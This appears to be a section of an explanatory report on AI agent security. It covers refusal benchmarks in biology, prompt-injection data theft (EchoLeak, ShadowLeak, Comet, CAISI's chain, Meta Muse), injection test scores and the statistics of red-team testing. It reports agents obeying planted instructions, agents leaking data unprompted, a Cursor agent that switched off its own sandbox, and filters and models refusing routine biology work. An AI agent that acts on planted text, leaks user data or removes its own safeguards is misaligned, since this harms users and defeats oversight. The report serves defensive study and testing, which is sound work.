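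Filters outside the model seem to cause part of the problem. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes a setup in which GPT-5.5 was only supposed to judge whether a task was acceptable, not carry it out. The API filter blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks before the model could decide, and the model rejected another 20 per cent, for a total of 60 per cent. ChatGPT agent's design could avoid some of these errors, because its fast classifier sends biological text to a reasoning monitor instead of blocking it immediately.

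Grok 4.6 achieved a better balance on LatchBio's test, refusing 59.2 per cent of the disguised dangerous tasks and completing 64.8 per cent of the routine ones. xAI says it was the only model tested to score above 50 per cent on both measures. LatchBio attributes the result mainly to the model's own judgement rather than to input classifiers. It also found that the latest version of Grok 4.6 did significantly better than earlier versions with the same name, so the name alone does not identify which safeguards were tested.

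OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. The company tested Astra with jailbreaks from earlier campaigns and new automated attacks, but its summary of the results includes no figures for biology. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk, so account reviews can affect how the model responds even to users who haven't been banned.

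The next release partly reversed this progress. GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI responded by adjusting both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, which thezvi considers only a partial remedy. Stricter refusals can reduce the harm from a jailbreak without fixing the weakness that allowed it. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused a screening-evasion task when its classifiers were off, and OpenAI corrected this before release.

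## Hidden instructions and connectors: how an agent is made to leak data

The biological safeguards screen for dangerous requests and dangerous answers, but a prompt injection may involve neither. For example, the user asks for something harmless and the agent fills in an ordinary form, but instructions injected by a stranger determine what the agent enters.

### Why an agent obeys a stranger

A language model receives its context as one long sequence of text. The developer's instructions usually come first, then the user's request, then everything the agent has read while working, such as emails, web pages and the output of its own programs. Labels mark where each part came from, and developers train the model to give the user's request more weight than text from a web page.

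The model learns this ranking from examples and can get it wrong. Older software often separates data from commands more firmly. A well-written shopping site, for instance, passes a customer's name to its database in a slot that the database never runs as a command. A language model has no such slot, so to summarise an email it has to interpret the whole text, including any instructions it contains.

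Training the model to ignore every instruction from outside would not work either. A user may ask the agent to do what a colleague requested in an email, or to install a program by following the guide on its website. The model therefore has to identify which instructions serve the user's purpose, and attackers write theirs to look as if they serve it.

Developers can mark the boundary between trusted instructions and outside content more clearly. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions spotlighting, a Microsoft technique for isolating untrusted text. Clearer marking should reduce mistakes, but the model can still follow instructions hidden in that text.

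### What a leak requires

An injection can succeed without leaking anything, for instance by making the agent recommend the wrong product. To steal data, an attacker needs an agent that can reach private data, reads text the attacker can influence and can send data out. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

The company dinner shows how the three combine. Suppose some guests mentioned medical diets in the email thread, and a stranger posted a review containing an instruction aimed at AI agents on a restaurant's page.

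1. The user asks the agent to find a venue and send an enquiry.
2. The agent opens the email thread to find the dates. The guests' medical details are now in its context, although it doesn't need them yet.
3. The agent opens the restaurant's page and reads the review along with the menu. The review directs it to enter the guests' details in a form on another website.
4. The agent takes this for part of the booking process. Restaurants do ask about diets, so the instruction seems to fit the task.
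5. The agent fills in the form and submits it. The stranger, who runs the other website, now has the details.
6. The agent returns to the restaurant's page and sends the real enquiry. The user gets the venue they wanted and has no reason to suspect anything.

Defences can stop this attack at several steps. If the connector returned only the lines about dates, the agent would have nothing to leak. Safety training is meant to prevent the mistake in step 4. A list of permitted websites would block step 5. Asking the user for confirmation might also block it, if the user noticed that the form belonged to a different site.

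Limits on where data can go still work after an attacker has fooled the model. OpenAI said it barred deep research from making up web addresses to reduce the chance of a leak "even after a successful prompt injection".

A stranger who wanted the company's salary list instead would need the agent to fetch it from the cloud drive. A connector that could open only the files the user had chosen would prevent this, but returning fewer lines from the email thread would not.

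### Where attackers plant the instructions

Testers usually organise their attacks by where the hostile text enters. The table gives the main families, with the most useful limit on each.

| Entry point | Tool the attacker misuses | Way out | Limit that can block the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text on a web page, such as a review | Browser | A form, or a web address that contains the data | Permitted sites only, and confirmation before the agent submits a form |
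| Text on a page that people can't see but the agent can read | Browser | The same | Permitted sites only, and filters that scan the page before the agent reads it |
| Documents, emails and calendar invitations | The connector's search and read functions | An image or link whose address contains the data, a message, or a shared file | Access only to the items the task needs, and no automatic loading of images from unknown sites |
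| Code, files and responses from other tools | Terminal | An upload or other network request | No network access by default, and passwords stored where the agent can't read them |

An attacker can put visible text on a website without owning it, because many sites let strangers post comments or reviews. Anthropic points out that browser agents can visit addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, and that an attacker who influences the agent can exploit any of these actions. A browser therefore exposes the agent to hostile text and also gives it several ways to send data out.

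Web pages can also contain text that a person would never notice, such as text in the same colour as the background. A text browser reads the page's underlying content and may pick up words that never appear on the screen. A visual browser reads the page as displayed, so it will miss some of these words, but it may still read text too small or faint for a person. Hidden text makes the user's supervision less useful, because someone watching the agent would see an ordinary page and could notice the attack only from what the agent did next.

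When a connector gives an agent access to the user's mailbox, an attacker can email hidden instructions instead of guessing which sites the user will visit. The mailbox also holds private data, so this one connection meets two of the three conditions for a leak.

Researchers disclosed several attacks of this kind in 2025, after the companies had started to repair them. In June, the security company Aim Security described EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's mail and documents. The attacker only had to send an email containing hidden instructions. When an employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files. The instructions made Copilot put private data into the address of an image, and the employee's browser sent that data to the attacker when it tried to load the image, without the employee clicking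 on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

In August, the security company Zenity demonstrated a similar leak through ChatGPT's connector to Google Drive. A shared document contained hidden instructions, and when the user asked ChatGPT to summarise it, ChatGPT searched the drive for API keys and placed them in an image address. Unlike EchoLeak, which used material that Copilot had retrieved to answer the employee's question, Zenity's attack made ChatGPT search for secrets unrelated to the user's request.

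ShadowLeak, an attack that the security company Radware published in September, affected OpenAI's deep research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Instructions hidden in an email made the agent open a web address containing the user's personal data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer could not have detected it by monitoring its own network. OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware published it. OpenAI had announced in February that deep research could not visit arbitrary addresses, so either the rule had changed or the attack exploited a gap in it.

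Two of these cases used images to get data out, which shows how hard it is to define a safe network request. A request that only downloads a picture still sends the requested address to whoever runs the server. The launch limits on ChatGPT agent's terminal allowed such downloads, so their protection depended on which servers the terminal could contact and who could read the requests those servers received.

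Code and tool outputs are promising places for an attacker to plant instructions because agents rely on them to decide what to do next. The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) lists some of the leaks OpenAI tests for, including forwarding API keys and uploading a credentials file. A stolen key can be worse than a stolen document because the attacker can keep using it after the agent finishes its task.

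NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes what the company's red team found in six months of testing agents. The agents it exploited typically didn't restrict who could use them, could run any code, had unrestricted network access, and could read passwords stored as plain text. When network access was limited, the testers had to carry out every step through the agent, which made their attacks slower and less reliable.

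But even then, the testers could often get the agent to reveal credentials in the chat. Some of the agents held one employee's credentials and answered anyone on the company's internal network, so a colleague could obtain the credentials this way, although an outsider who cannot see the chat could not. Testers who consider only outsiders would miss attacks by one user of the agent on another.

NVIDIA also found that using a second model to check the agent's commands was a weak defence. Programmers install packages and run tests all the time, so the checking model tends to approve these commands even when an attacker has influenced what they do. The red team recommends limits that the agent cannot change, such as blocking all network connections except those the task needs. NVIDIA makes one of the isolation tools it recommends, but the advice doesn't depend on that product.

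Other AI agents are a newer source of hostile text. OpenAI tested this in 2026 with a browsing task in which the agent had no internet connection but could find a simulated message board. The posts encouraged it to disclose private information, among other things. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 per cent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 per cent. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27 per cent and never followed them. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52 per cent figure does not indicate how often Sol would follow such instructions in normal use.

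### ChatGPT agent's resistance rates

In February 2025, OpenAI named data theft as a danger of deep research, but its published injection test did not measure that danger. All five attack types were meant to change what the agent told the user, for example by making it advertise a website. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI added tests in which the attacker tried to steal data.

The table shows the share of cases in which each agent resisted. Operator 4o and Operator o3 were two versions of OpenAI's earlier browser agent, named after the models they ran on.

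| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator o3 | Operator 4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, text browser, synthetic examples | 99.5% | – | – |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Theft of data the agent must fetch, visual browser | 67% | 75% | 58% |

Some press accounts compared ChatGPT agent only with Operator 4o, which made ChatGPT agent look better on all three visual tests. But Operator o3 did better than ChatGPT agent on both tests of data theft. ChatGPT agent had therefore become better at ignoring irrelevant instructions on a page but not clearly better at protecting the user's data, and it had more tools through which that data could leak.

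OpenAI does not report the number of cases, so it is hard to know how much of the difference is due to chance. If each agent faced a separate random sample, the eight-point gap on fetched data would need roughly 250 cases per agent to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The two-point gap on data in the conversation would need about 3,200 per agent, so it is safer to treat those scores, 78 and 80 per cent, as a tie.

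The source of the attacks may also have affected the scores. OpenAI generated the text-browser examples synthetically, and they succeeded only 0.5 per cent of the time. It based the visual-browser tests on scenarios from red-teaming, and in those tests even irrelevant instructions succeeded 5 per cent of the time. The different browsers may explain part of this gap, but attacks that people have worked on are probably also harder to resist. A developer that tested only with synthetic pages could make its agent look much safer than it is.

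The agent did worst when it had to fetch the data, but this does not show that fetched data was easier to steal from the finished product. The two theft tests may have used different scenarios, and one set may have been harder. They also covered only the model's behaviour. OpenAI's monitors and confirmation requests would have had more chances to interrupt an attack that involved fetching data, because it takes more steps.

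An attack would also have had to get past the agent's other defences, so the 67 per cent score does not mean that an attacker could rob a third of users. OpenAI measured one of these defences separately and found that the agent asked for confirmation in 91.0 per cent of the cases where it should have. It did so before 99.9 per cent of high-stakes messages and 100 per cent of permission changes, such as those to a document in cloud storage. OpenAI considers the 91 per cent an underestimate because of faults in the test.

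These are good results, but they come from a test of ordinary mistakes. An injection might persuade the agent that it doesn't need to ask, or that the user has already agreed. To find out, testers have to attack the agent with confirmations switched on and record whether it still asks before sending data out.

### Anthropic's browser tests of 2025

Later that year, Anthropic published tests of its Claude browser extension that did include other defences. The tests used an automated attacker that combined injection techniques already known to work. The attacker adapted to the model and had 100 attempts in each test environment.

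Without safeguards, 8.0 per cent of the attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the comparison. The extension's original safeguards reduced this only to 7.6 per cent, while the improved safeguards reduced it to 1.4 per cent. For the older Claude Sonnet 4, the rate fell from 13.8 per cent without safeguards to 2.0 per cent with the improved ones. The improved safeguards therefore made more difference than choosing the better model.

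Each result rests on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, but these came from only a few dozen environments if the attacker used all its attempts. Per-attack rates also don't show whether the successes were spread across many environments or came from a few weak ones. PYMNTS rounded the result to 1 per cent and described it as a meaningful risk, not a solved problem.

Another test of the same model was far less reassuring. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks from Gray Swan succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten attempts and 63 per cent within 100. Against some rival models, attacks succeeded as often as 92 per cent of the time. The two tests used different attacks and counted different things, so neither test gives the model's true failure rate.

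The setting mattered just as much for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of the attacks succeeded in 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards, according to VentureBeat. When the model operated a graphical interface and used extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. A company that read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the same model use a browser.

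### The models of 2026

Developers now report much lower rates, but these still depend on the attacker. OpenAI's main internal tests use GPT-Red, an automated attacker that can observe a model's response and try again. OpenAI reports separate results for direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, and indirect attacks, in which the instructions come from outside material. Only the indirect tests imitate an outsider trying to steal a user's data.

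The distinction between direct and indirect injection is easy to miss in announcements. The Hacker News reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a direct injection test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives Sol's failure rates as about 0.05 per cent for direct attacks and 3.77 per cent for indirect ones. Indirect attacks, the kind that matters for data theft, thus succeeded about 75 times as often as the direct ones in the headline figure.

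GPT-6 Astra cut the indirect failure rate to 0.21 per cent. OpenAI averaged this rate over individual queries, so it is not the chance that an attacker would succeed at least once in many attempts. OpenAI had also trained Astra against similar attacks from GPT-Red, so the score may be a less reliable guide to how the model would handle an attacker with new ideas.

Gray Swan's test helps check this because its attacks come from outside OpenAI. The version in OpenAI's report has 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's 2026 contests, covering coding, computer use and other tools. Their goals include stealing data, destroying data and making unauthorised payments. People could adapt their attacks during the contests, but the test uses a fixed set of attacks that are not adapted to the new model. The result is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the harmful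 behaviours tested.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, reports results from a Gray Swan test with the same name and 15-attempt limit. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these results, in which lower figures are better.

| Model | Anthropic's figure | OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
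| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by seven points. The companies may have used different attacks, model versions or safeguards, so Opus 5's 2.0 per cent should not be compared directly with Astra's 8.5 per cent. Comparing each model with Sol is fairer. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's test, while Astra's was just under a third of Sol's in OpenAI's. This suggests that Opus 5 was more resistant than Astra, but the evidence is indirect and each company was reporting on its own model.

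Gray Swan's test also shows a smaller improvement from Sol to Astra than OpenAI's internal test. Astra's failure rate was about a third of Sol's against Gray Swan's attacks and about an eighteenth against GPT-Red's. The two tests use different measures, but one would expect this gap if Astra had learned to resist GPT-Red in particular.

Even the ranking of the models can change from one test to another. In OpenAI's indirect tests, the less capable GPT-5.6 models, Terra (3.32 per cent) and Luna (2.94 per cent), failed slightly less often than Sol. In the Gray Swan results quoted by Schneier on Security, Sol was the most resistant of the GPT-5.6 models.

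OpenAI's older connector test, which puts known attacks into the text that a tool returns to the model, gives the clearest example of a misleading score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a perfect 1.000 for the August version of Sol, and GPT-5.3 Instant had already scored 0.998. But one of Gray Swan's attacks would get through to Sol within 15 attempts at least a fifth of the time. The versions tested may have differed, but the gap is probably mainly because the connector attacks were old and the models had learned to resist them. OpenAI dropped the test from Astra's evaluation because recent models were already scoring at or near the maximum.

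Opus 5 also did well in Anthropic's own software. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on its browser agent succeeded across 129 scenarios. If these scenarios were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent. But real attackers will concentrate on whatever the test left out. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

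These rates may not apply to later models. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the new models for long tasks involving slides, spreadsheets and other documents, which may contain both private data and text from strangers. In early tests, GPT-6.2 Astra resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra. That doesn't prove it is worse at resisting injections, but OpenAI uses GPT-Red to test for both, so the earlier injection tests should be repeated on the new model.

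Making agents more resistant to attackers does not prevent the leaks they cause on their own. OpenAI tested its 2026 models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, where every task had a safe solution. It ran the test with and without a written policy, on by default for users, that tells the model when to ask for their approval.

The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of data leaks from 14.1 to 8.8 per cent. Astra leaked much less often, but the policy did not reduce its rate, which was 4.3 per cent without the policy and 4.5 per cent with it. Perhaps Astra already asked for confirmation in the obvious cases, and the remaining leaks came from actions it didn't recognise as sharing data. A confirmation rule can't prevent such leaks, because the agent must recognise that it is about to share data before it can ask.

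## Attacks that chain several sites or flaws

Most of the leaks described so far needed one planted instruction and one way to send data out. Some attackers instead combine several weaknesses, none of which would do much harm alone. Agents make this easier because they carry text from one website to the next and are often logged in to both.

In the dinner example, the restaurant's page shows reviews by strangers, the booking site keeps the user logged in, and the user's mailbox may be open in another tab. This is safe in an ordinary browser because nothing in a review can reach the mailbox, but an agent that can both read the review and open the mailbox connects the two.

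### The barriers between websites

Browsers keep sites apart with the same-origin policy, which stops code from one origin (roughly, a website's address) from reading or changing content from another. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) gives the example of a user who has a bank's site and an attacker's site open at the same time. The attacker's site can't read the bank's page. The University of Washington points out that the user can still move data between the two, for instance by copying an account number from one tab to another. However, the user does this deliberately and can see where the number is going.

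Cross-site request forgery is a well-known gap in this separation. When someone logs in, the site stores a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with later requests to identify the user. An attacker's page may be able to make the browser send such a request to the bank, which then treats it as the user's own. Web developers spent years building defences against this attack.

An agent has to cross these barriers to do some of the tasks its user asks for, such as comparing a quote in an email with the prices on three websites. The browser treats the agent's actions as the user's, so the old defences don't block them.

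Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* describes an attack of this kind from August 2025 on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. The attacker posted a Reddit comment containing instructions for the agent, and a user asked Comet to summarise the discussion. The agent collected the user's email address from their Perplexity account and a one-time login code from their Gmail, then posted both as a reply to the comment, which allowed the attacker to take over the Perplexity account. All three websites had worked normally: Reddit displayed a comment, Perplexity sent a code to the account's owner, and Gmail showed an email to the logged-in user.

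Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes several data thefts that relied on the lethal trifecta. In another attack, the agent quietly logged the user in to the attacker's account, where the user might then type private information, so the agent did not have to send any data itself. Trail of Bits doesn't name the browsers it tested because their makers declined to coordinate the disclosure.

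In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with agents and found little consistency among them. ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could all read content from one site embedded in a page from another. Microsoft's Copilot in Edge could not, but it freely read other open tabs. Firefox gave its agent only the text of the outer page, which is safer but much less useful.

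The researchers stole data across sites in Atlas. They found the conditions for the same attack in the other three browsers that read embedded content, but did not find a prompt injection that worked on them. They argue that the same-origin policy in such browsers is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. They recommend that people avoid browsers with agents for now.

One remedy is to extend the policy to agents. Trail of Bits proposes that the browser keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation. The agent could send requests anywhere if the list is empty, only to the listed origin if there is one, and nowhere if there are two or more.

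This rule would stop the Comet attack, but it would also keep the agent from planning the company dinner, because it could no longer search for restaurants after opening the email thread. The user could find the dates in one session and search in a new one, but would then be carrying the data between sites again. Google's looser rule for Chrome limits the agent to origins related to the task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it is unclear how Chrome decides what is related, or whether a malicious page could influence that decision.

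### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent

The best-known chained attack on an agent combined planted instructions with ordinary software flaws. It came from CAISI's work with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The CAISI team used early access from OpenAI to learn how the system's parts fitted together, and later attacked the released product.

CAISI found two previously unknown conventional security flaws in ChatGPT agent, with help from the agent itself. The team at first thought that the product's other protections would stop anyone from exploiting them. It later found that it could get past those protections by combining the flaws with a prompt injection that hijacked the agent. The full chain worked about half the time.

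Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used the chain to control the computer systems the agent could reach during that session. The attacker could also have impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in, without needing a password, because a site accepts anyone who holds a logged-in session. On the restaurant's booking site, for example, an impersonator could cancel reservations or read the user's contact details.

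Direct control of the computer is worse than an ordinary prompt injection, where the attacker has to use planted text to get the model to take every step. The model may refuse or ask the user for confirmation, and an attacker with direct control could presumably avoid both obstacles.

CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. OpenAI doesn't describe the fix, but the speed suggests that the company changed conventional code rather than training the model to resist hijacking, which takes longer and never works perfectly. Removing any one flaw that the chain depends on is enough to stop the whole attack.

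CAISI attacked a product that customers were already using, so testing before the launch had missed the chain. OpenAI doesn't say whether the flaws were present in the versions that earlier testers received. Its published prompt-injection scores could not have revealed the problem, because they measured only the model's behaviour.

The 50 per cent figure needs some caution because OpenAI does not report how many attempts CAISI made or why some failed. If CAISI succeeded in five of ten attempts, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the work led to security improvements, but refers readers to the companies for the details. The rate therefore comes from OpenAI, whose own product was compromised, though the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate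 it.

### The arithmetic of a chain

If an attack has three independent steps that succeed 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time, the whole attack succeeds about half the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504). That happens to be close to CAISI's result, but OpenAI has not published success rates for the individual steps.

The table shows what happens when the attacker can try again or the developer adds a barrier.

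| Situation | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 50.4% |
| Up to three attempts at the whole chain | 1 − 0.496³ | 87.8% |
| One attempt, with two tries at each step | 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.91 | 86.5% |
| The last step succeeds only 1% of the time, one attempt | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.01 | 0.7% |
| The same, up to 100 attempts | 1 − 0.9928¹⁰⁰ | about 51% |
| The last step is impossible | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0 | 0% |

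If an attacker can retry a failed step without restarting the chain, one retry per step helps almost as much as three attempts at the whole chain. A page that the agent reloads after an error might allow such a retry.

The difference between 1 per cent and zero is also larger than it looks, because an attacker who keeps trying may eventually get through unless one of the barriers never fails.

A model's training can't provide such a barrier. NIST describes a competition run by Gray Swan in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 advanced models. Every model was hijacked at least once. A technical limit can bring an attack's chance of success closer to zero, for example by cutting the agent's computer off from the attacker's server, but only if nobody finds a way around it. CAISI's first judgement of its two flaws in effect gave one step in the chain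 no chance of success, which turned out to be wrong.

As with the layers of biological safeguards, the steps may not be independent, since a text that fools the agent once will probably fool it again. If every attempt that passed the second step in the example had also passed the first, the two steps together would succeed 80 per cent of the time instead of 72, and the whole chain 56 per cent. Multiplying separately measured rates can therefore give the wrong answer, so it is safer to run the full attack. If that takes too long, testers should measure each step only in runs where the earlier steps succeeded.

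Exploits for conventional software flaws often work every time once the conditions are right, while a model may respond differently to the same text on each run. Much of the uncertainty in CAISI's chain may therefore have come from the hijacking step. The software flaws would still have been a risk if that step rarely succeeded, because a later model or a better-written instruction could raise its success rate.

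### Chains disclosed in 2026

Researchers found several more chains the following year. AgentForger, which the security company Zenity reported to OpenAI on 4 June, began with cross-site request forgery, an old type of web attack. It targeted Workspace Agents, a ChatGPT feature that lets employees build agents connected to services such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive. If an employee clicked a specially made link, ChatGPT created a new agent in the employee's name that followed the attacker's instructions.

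Zenity Labs, the company's research arm, describes this as forging an entire agent instead of a single request. A classic forged request performs one action, such as a payment, whereas the forged agent could run on a schedule, read the employee's accounts and email the results to the attacker. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw*, the employee had to be logged in, have access to Workspace Agents and already have connected at least one service. Many employees at a company that uses the feature would meet those conditions. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* reports that OpenAI resolved the issue within four days.

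BragJack, which the company Forever Security disclosed in September, had a much harder first step because it required the victim to have a malicious browser extension installed. The extension could then send commands to the browser's agent as if they came from the agent's own service. In Comet, the researchers used a test website that Perplexity protected less carefully than its main one. The agent accepted commands from both sites. Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome* reports that the researchers made Comet read the last five emails in a test account, summarise them and send the summary to another address.

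The same company also tested the browsers built into five AI coding assistants, whose makers had relaxed some browser rules so that the AI could preview a developer's work. In Cursor, a page could hide a command behind a harmless-looking button, and the developer approved the command with one keypress. Cursor's sandbox, which is supposed to confine such commands, blocked it. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) notes that the attack did not work every time and that Cursor has fixed the flaw. Even so, the table should not count a barrier that the agent can remove as a zero.

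Meta designed Muse, the personal agent it launched on 8 September, on the assumption that someone might turn it against its user. Each user's agent runs in a closed-off part of its own cloud computer. A monitor called Sentinel checks everything that leaves, and the passwords and access tokens for the user's accounts are stored where the agent should not be able to reach them. On 20 November, the security firm NebuSec published an attack chain that got past all of these defences, starting from a single malicious web page. Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta Muse*, counts three weaknesses in the chain.

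The first flaw was in the browser Muse uses for jobs such as making PDFs, and it gave the researchers control inside the closed-off part. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* reports that they then used a weakness in how Sentinel handles outgoing requests to send the user's conversations and stored memories to an outside server. The user saw no approval prompt. A third flaw, in the Linux operating system, gave them control of the whole cloud computer, including the stored credentials and Sentinel itself.

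*A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports NebuSec's claim that each control worked as designed. That seems too favorable a description of Sentinel if one of the weaknesses was in how it handled requests. The design did divide the damage into stages, since the first two flaws exposed conversations and memories but not the credentials. The researchers also did not reach other users' computers, though this doesn't prove that nobody could. NebuSec says that Muse's team fixed everything before publication, but Meta had not publicly confirmed this when The Hacker News published its report on 21 November.

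### What testers need in order to find a chain

CAISI's attack depended on software flaws, a hijacked model and a user's logged-in sessions. A team with only the model or only the code could not have found it. Testers need the complete product and accounts on several websites that the agent can use in one session.

Finding chained attacks requires people who understand both web security and machine learning. A web specialist may see that a flaw can be exploited only if the agent takes a certain action, but not realise that a prompt injection could make it do so. A prompt injection specialist may get the agent to open a strange page and see no harm in it. In an account of its own red-teaming published on Mondaq, a law firm warns that an agent's vulnerability may be a chain of ordinary-looking requests rather than one dramatic jailbreak.

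Old attacks are of limited use here. NIST found that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted previously tested hijacking attacks well, but attacks that testers developed for that model succeeded far more often. A chained attack must be tailored even more closely to the product because it depends on the particular software, permissions and connections around the model. CAISI's early access therefore probably mattered, even though the successful attack came after the release.

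Testers also need time to return to flaws that at first seem unexploitable. CAISI could easily have recorded its two flaws as unexploitable and moved on, and a team with only a few days might have had to. If testers kept a list of such flaws, they could try them again whenever someone finds a new way to hijack the agent or the developer adds a tool.

Changes to the surrounding system can also turn a harmless flaw into a dangerous one. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* describes a login check that was in use before Muse's launch. The check trusted requests with a certain label because only an internal component could add it. After Meta moved the system, requests from outside could carry the label too, and a researcher used this to read conversations and access tokens on employees' test machines. A test completed before the move might have passed the check.

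Developers may be reluctant to accept reports of incomplete chains. OpenAI declined Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report because it lacked an end-to-end prompt-injection attack. A company that receives many weak reports needs some standard of proof, but this one would also have excluded CAISI's two flaws until the team found the hijacking step.

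## What a fixed budget of attempts can show

A red team stops when its time, money or ideas run out. If it has found a working attack by then, the developer can repair the flaw. If it hasn't, the developer has to decide how much reassurance to take from the failed attempts, and a small number of them usually justifies very little.

### When every attempt fails

Suppose testers try 110 times to make an agent leak a file, and every attempt fails. The agent may still have a weakness that the testers missed by chance. If each attempt independently has the same chance p of success, the chance of 110 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹¹⁰. This equals 5 per cent when p is about 2.7 per cent. The 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 2.7 per cent, because at any higher rate the testers would have had more than a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. Dividing 3 by the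 number of failed attempts gives almost the same bound.

An attacker who made 100 attempts at a success rate of 2.7 per cent would have about a 93 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The clean result is therefore compatible with an agent that almost any persistent attacker could break, but also with a true success rate of zero.

The table shows how the bound changes with the number of failed attempts.

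| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 110 | 2.7% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

To keep the last figure down to 5 per cent, testers need about 58 failed attempts for every attempt the attacker might make. A few experts working by hand can't make that many if the attacker has 100 attempts, let alone 10,000.

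The calculation also needs a full count of the attempts, which the 179 biological submissions for ChatGPT agent don't provide.

### Why the bound is only a guide

Expert attempts are rarely independent. The 110 attempts might consist of 11 ideas, each in ten different wordings. If all ten wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the team has in effect made 11 attempts, and the upper bound rises from 2.7 to 24 per cent. In practice, the outcomes will be only partly correlated. If the correlation between attempts that share an idea is 0.5, a standard formula from survey statistics gives an effective sample of 110 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 20 attempts, and a bound of about 14 per cent.

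The same problem affects much larger tests. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast page from The Cognitive Revolution, describes a test in which FAR.AI made roughly 1,500 attacks by combining public jailbreaks with a few of its own. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood them, but FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If 1,500 failed attacks were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.2 per cent. But these attacks reused a limited set of mostly public techniques, which developers can study too, so the result is little evidence of how the models would fare against an attacker with a new technique.

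Experts usually start with whatever worked on similar products rather than choosing their attempts at random, so their failures may be more reassuring than the same number of failures by beginners. They also learn as they go, so an early failure is weak evidence about what they could do later.

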